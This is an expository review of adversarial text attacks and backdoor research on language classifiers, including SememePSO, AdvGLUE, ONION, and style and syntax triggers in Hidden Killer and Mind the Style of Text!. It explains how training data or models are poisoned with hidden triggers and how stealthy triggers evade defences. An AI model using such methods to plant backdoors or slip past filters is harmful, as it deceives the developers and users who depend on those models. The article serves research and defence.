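### SememePSO in the AdvGLUE benchmark

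A developer can use a fixed set of adversarial examples that people have already checked instead of running the attacks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents one such set, AdvGLUE, built with fourteen attack methods across five language tasks. AdvGLUE uses SememePSO to represent attacks that draw on a knowledge base, and 496 of its 4,978 test examples come from that method.

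Very few examples passed Wang and colleagues' checks. SememePSO's success rate on SST-2 fell from 89.08% to 8.29% after filtering. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples because they failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words, but such examples can still be valid. Of those that reached human annotators, roughly a third to a half passed, which required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. This breakdown doesn't support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of examples from existing attacks change the meaning or mislead human annotators.

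The surviving examples were hard for the models of the time. The language model ELECTRA averaged 93.16 on the ordinary version of the benchmark but 41.69 on AdvGLUE. On the knowledge-based examples, the tested models' accuracy ranged from about 45% to 70%. A fixed benchmark takes little compute to run and makes models easy to compare, but its examples target weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. Unlike a live attack, it can't search for new weaknesses in the model being tested.

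### What the attacks are for

In 2022, before the Dyrmishi study appeared, Qi was fourth of seven authors on a paper by Chen and colleagues that questioned whether adversarial changes need to be hard to notice. They argue that researchers use adversarial texts for four purposes and confuse their requirements. The texts can reveal security problems, measure robustness to varied input, help explain a model's decisions or serve as extra training data. Small, natural changes matter for training data, but in security an attacker wants to get a harmful message past a filter and have people understand it, even if it looks odd.

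On this view, much of the earlier research was poorly suited to security, and the paper names SememePSO as an example. Zang and colleagues tested SememePSO on sentiment and inference models, which few people have a reason to attack. The method needs a specialist knowledge base, many queries and prediction scores that a real filter would not reveal. Chen and colleagues propose that security research should prioritize success, validity and efficiency over small changes and good style. They also want attacks to work from the predicted label alone.

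To put this into practice, they assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic language, spam and sensitive information. They compared existing attacks with a simple one of their own, which imitates the crude disguises that people use online and needs no language resources. On five of the datasets, the results for SememePSO and the simple attack were:

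| Task | SememePSO success (%) | SememePSO queries | Simple attack success (%) | Simple attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.9 | 2,021 | 7.2 | 300 |
| Fake reviews | 23.8 | 1,628 | 38.7 | 219 |
| Toxic language | 66.9 | 233 | 72.4 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.9 | 1,946 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Sensitive information | 79.6 | 231 | 84.5 | 21 |

The simple attack beat SememePSO on all five with far fewer queries. BERT-ATTACK did better than the simple attack on three of the five, and DeepWordBug, at its higher setting, did better on toxic language. The spam result matters most for anyone reading a robustness test. No attack fooled the spam filter more than 2.2% of the time, so a success rate of 80% or 90% on film reviews is weak evidence of how easily a spammer could get through.

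Chen et al. and Dyrmishi et al. agree that an attack fails if readers no longer get the intended message, but they disagree about whether the text must also seem natural. Dyrmishi et al. argue that unnatural text is not a relevant threat because people will notice it. This argument is convincing for phishing and fake news, which only work if readers trust them, and Chen et al. concede that fluent text helps there. It is much less convincing for abuse, because an insult still hurts when it is spelled strangely.

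### The case for releasing the tools

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAttack's impact statement that someone could use the toolkit to attack real systems. They argue that researchers should face this risk instead of ignoring it, and that work on attacks encourages work on defences, as it has in computer vision.

The statement gives no evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm, but the 2022 paper offers some support for that claim. If people who want to evade filters already use simple tricks, a toolkit whose attacks mostly need prediction scores helps them little. The argument is weaker for OpenAttack's label-only and blind attacks, which an outsider could use against a live service. Developers, who have full access to their own models, gain more from the toolkit than outsiders do.

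## How the attack methods carried over to backdoor research

SememePSO and the other attacks in OpenAttack leave the victim model unchanged and search for mistakes it already makes. A backdoor attacker interferes during training and plants a mistake to use later. Between November 2020 and October 2021, Qi was first author of four papers on backdoors in text classifiers, three presenting attacks and one presenting a defence. He shares equal credit with Yangyi Chen on three of the four, including one on which Mukai Li is also credited equally, and with Yuan Yao and Sophia Xu on the other.

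### What a backdoor attack is

Backdoor attacks usually poison the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training texts and gives those texts the same label, called the target label. The trigger can be any feature that a model can learn to recognize, such as a rare word. A model trained on these texts along with normal ones learns the task, but also learns to give the target label whenever the trigger appears. A spam filter with such a backdoor would sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any message containing the trigger. Its owner probably wouldn't notice, because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger.

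The attacker needs some way to influence training. Many developers download datasets or ready-made models from third parties, so an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset or a model that already has a backdoor.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, point out that adversarial changes vary from text to text, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance. The two kinds of attack also differ in other ways:

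| | Adversarial attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | When the model is in use | During training, then again when the model is in use |
| What the attacker controls | The input text | Training data or the whole training process, and later the input text |
| What counts as success | A wrong prediction on a text whose true label has not changed | The target label on texts with the trigger, and normal predictions on all others |

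Backdoor papers therefore report attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is now the share of test texts containing the trigger that the model gives the target label, counting only texts whose true label is different. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on normal texts, which should stay close to that of a model without a backdoor. Success rates near 100% are common because the attacker creates the weakness rather than having to find one. Hiding the trigger from people and software is harder.

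### Detecting inserted words

Early backdoor attacks on text inserted a meaningless word such as "cf" or a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie". *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is a defence against these triggers. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. OpenAttack uses it to grade fluency, and ONION uses it to find words that don't belong. Each word in an incoming text gets a suspicion score,

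f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_0 is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i is its perplexity without word i. A high score means that the text reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the victim model. In one example, a review contains the phrase "will leave frowns on mn more than a few faces". ONION deletes the trigger "mn" and also the harmless word "screen" from earlier in the sentence, and the backdoor stays inactive.

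Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 points and clean accuracy by about one point. Its effect depends on removing the trigger word. With BERT on SST-2, the attack always succeeded when the trigger word remained and succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION removed about three quarters of the trigger words, but more than two fifths of the words it deleted from poisoned texts were normal ones.

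Qi and colleagues' figures suggest that deleting normal words is related to lower accuracy, although they write that the two seem unrelated. The model classified 90% of normal sentences correctly when ONION left them intact, but about 82% of those that lost at least one word. Sentences with unusual words may be harder to classify anyway, so the deletions may not account for the whole gap.

In its appendix, the paper explicitly borrows one method from the earlier work on attacks, adapting the particle swarm of Zang and colleagues to choose which words to delete. Each particle is a version of the text with some words missing, and versions with lower perplexity score better. The swarm took longer than the simple rule and did no better overall. Against rare-word triggers in a BiLSTM trained on SST-2, it reduced the attack success rate by 63 points, compared with 46 for the rule, but it lowered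 clean accuracy by 4.5 points instead of 0.9. The printed velocity formula has the same sign error as the original. If the code follows it, the comparison may understate how well a swarm can perform.

The link between ONION and the earlier use of perplexity is an inference. Qi worked on both papers, and the OpenAttack preprint appeared two months before ONION's, but the ONION paper doesn't cite OpenAttack.

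ONION is much weaker against inserted sentences, since each word in a fluent sentence fits the words around it. On SST-2, the success rate of a sentence trigger against BERT fell only from 100% to about 76%. When the team used ONION to clean the training data instead, the rate fell by just three points, because the leftover words served as triggers. ONION also has little to delete when the trigger isn't made of extra words, as in all three of Qi's attack papers.

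### Word substitutions as a trigger

*Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) uses a pattern of word substitutions as the trigger. It takes the substitutes from HowNet under nearly the same sememe rule as SememePSO, and cites Zang and colleagues' results as the reason for choosing that rule. This is the most direct link between Qi's work on adversarial examples and his work on backdoors.

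SememePSO searches for word substitutes that fool an already trained model. In "Turn the Combination Lock", a second network, the trigger inserter, learns which substitutes to choose while the victim model learns to respond to them. The title refers to a lock because a particular combination of substitutes activates the backdoor. The attacker has to control the whole training process, so publishing a poisoned dataset is not enough.

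Against BERT on SST-2, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Clean accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 90.3% for a model without a backdoor. ONION lowered the attack's success rate only to 92.9%, but it lowered that of a rare-word attack from 100% to 17.8%. A version that did not learn the pattern, and instead always picked the rarest of the same substitutes, succeeded only 55.2% of the time.

Using sememes mattered less than learning which substitutions to make. When WordNet synonyms replaced the sememe-based substitutes, the attack's success rate was 92.1% on SST-2 and changed by less than one percentage point on the other two datasets. SST-2 has the shortest texts of the three, so a longer list of substitutes probably helps most when there are few words to replace. With the ONION defense running, the gap between the two versions on SST-2 widened to 16 points.

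Some substitutions are as doubtful as replacing "pie" with "ham". In news texts, "years" of legal wrangling became "weeks", and "stock options" became "load keys". Even so, when three annotators voted on whether texts looked altered, they flagged only 19 of 50 texts poisoned by substitution. They also flagged 18 of 150 normal texts. They caught 46 of 50 texts poisoned by inserting rare words.

Other researchers have since confirmed that the attack is hard to stop. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that the attack succeeded 92.25% of the time on SST-2, and that the paper's defence lowered this by only 2.69 points. The defence looks for words that are out of place in their context, which a good substitute usually isn't.

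### Style and sentence structure as triggers

The other two attacks drop word substitution and rewrite whole sentences. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, use one style-transfer model for both kinds of attack. It can rewrite a sentence in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. The adversarial attack tries rewrites in all five styles, with at most 50 queries per text, until one fools the victim model. The backdoor attack picks a single style and teaches the model to associate it with the target label. The results against BERT, in per cent, were:

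| Dataset | Adversarial success | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 91.7 |
| Hate speech | 51.3 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 92.4 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 58.4 | 97.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The two success rates measure different things, but the hate speech row shows how the aim has changed. Qi and colleagues suspect that the adversarial attack does poorly on hate speech because abusive words reveal the label and are hard to paraphrase. A backdoor attacker can leave those words in, since the model has learned to give the target label whenever it detects the style.

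The choice of style shows the same change. In the paper's worked example of an adversarial attack, the tweet version is the one that fools the model. A good backdoor trigger, however, has to be easy for the model to detect without looking unusual to people. Tweets were the worst of the five styles as triggers, with a success rate of 72.3%, and the hardest for BERT to recognize. BERT distinguished tweet-style rewrites from original reviews with 78% accuracy, compared with 95% for the Bible style, which worked best as a trigger.

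*Hidden Killer* follows the same principle, using a sentence structure as the trigger. The attack rewrites sentences to open with a subordinate clause, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Qi and colleagues chose this structure because, of those their paraphrasing model handled well, it was the rarest in the training data. That model is SCPN, one of the sentence-level attacks in OpenAttack. According to the paper, SCPN's creators built it for adversarial attacks.

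Against BERT on SST-2, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.2% for a model without a backdoor. ONION lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point and barely affected the style attack. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it appears, because ONION looks for extra words and neither attack relies on them.

Qi and colleagues tried defences that rewrite the whole sentence. When they translated each test sentence into Chinese and back, the backdoor attack still succeeded 91.6% of the time. Rewriting every sentence into a very common structure reduced the success rate to 62.0%, but accuracy on clean sentences fell by almost 12 points, so they consider this defence impractical. They would prefer a trusted organization to publish signed datasets and models.

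The concern for natural-looking text in both papers comes from research on adversarial examples, but the reason for it is partly new. A poisoned text in a public dataset has to pass inspection before anyone trains on it. When the attacker trains the model privately and publishes only the model, nobody else sees the training texts, so text needs to look natural only when the attacker uses the trigger.

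### Whether the meaning survives

Validity remains a problem, as annotators in *Mind the Style of Text!* found that only 49.5% of the successful adversarial examples kept the original sentiment. The paper describes this as comparable to earlier results, but the figure for SememePSO on the same dataset was 72.0%. The poisoned texts may keep the sentiment more often, since the adversarial search selects rewrites that change the model's prediction, and some of those rewrites will also have changed the sentiment.

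Rewriting a text can change its meaning, which can inflate a backdoor attack's success rate. If a negative review becomes positive when rewritten, a model without a backdoor will also give it the target label "positive". *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises this possibility for the style attack. Running the same rewritten texts through a model without a backdoor would show how much of the success comes from the backdoor.

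Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), measured how similar poisoned SST-2 texts were to the originals, on a scale where 100 means the same. Texts with inserted rare words scored 93, those with an inserted sentence 84, those from the syntax attack 66 and those from the style attack 59. The triggers that best evade ONION appear to change the meaning most, although an automatic similarity score can't show whether the original label still applies.

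### OpenBackdoor as a shared test framework

The same paper introduces OpenBackdoor, an open-source toolkit with twelve attacks and five defences. The paper's six authors include Yangyi Chen, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, but not Qi.

OpenBackdoor resembles OpenAttack in purpose. Both put many methods behind a common interface and measure the quality of altered texts in similar ways. Their shared design and overlapping authors suggest that one toolkit influenced the other, though this is an inference. Cui and colleagues do say that their requirement that a changed text keep its meaning comes from research on adversarial examples.

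OpenAttack needs only a finished model to query, while OpenBackdoor also runs the training that plants the backdoor and can apply a defence before or after training. Cui and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which the attacker releases a dataset, a general pre-trained model or a model already adapted to a task. They argue that earlier papers mixed these up and so made unfair comparisons. For example, the combination-lock attack requires control over training, which an attacker who only releases a poisoned dataset doesn't have.

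The toolkit also includes a new defence, CUBE, which clusters the training texts by how a model represents them and removes suspicious clusters. Unlike ONION, it doesn't rely on the trigger being an odd word.

### Whether the results hold for larger language models

The BERT model in most of these tests has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but recent papers on defending language models still use Qi's attacks as test cases. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes the syntax and style attacks, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses the syntax attack and two attacks that insert text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) studies the threat of style triggers to large language models.

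This continued use shows that researchers still consider the attacks worth defending against, but it is only weak evidence that the 2021 success rates carry over. The pruning paper cites *Mind the Style of Text!* for the style attack's success rate of over 90%. Both defence papers also use the sentence structure that Qi and colleagues chose in 2021, so a defence could do well against that structure and fail against another. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticizes this reliance on fixed triggers, the use of overly simple datasets, and the lack of attackers who adapt to the defence.

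The older experiments give mixed evidence about how well these attacks would work on large language models. In *Hidden Killer*, BERT was much better than BiLSTM at recognizing the rewritten sentences, and the attack succeeded more often against it. Qi and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be easier to backdoor because they learn subtle features more readily. But Cui and colleagues found that success rates changed considerably when users trained a poisoned model further on a large dataset or when the test texts were long, and they warn that earlier results may overstate how well the attacks work. Large language models can probably learn triggers based on style or syntax too, but the success rates measured on BERT don't reliably predict how often such a backdoor would work in them.
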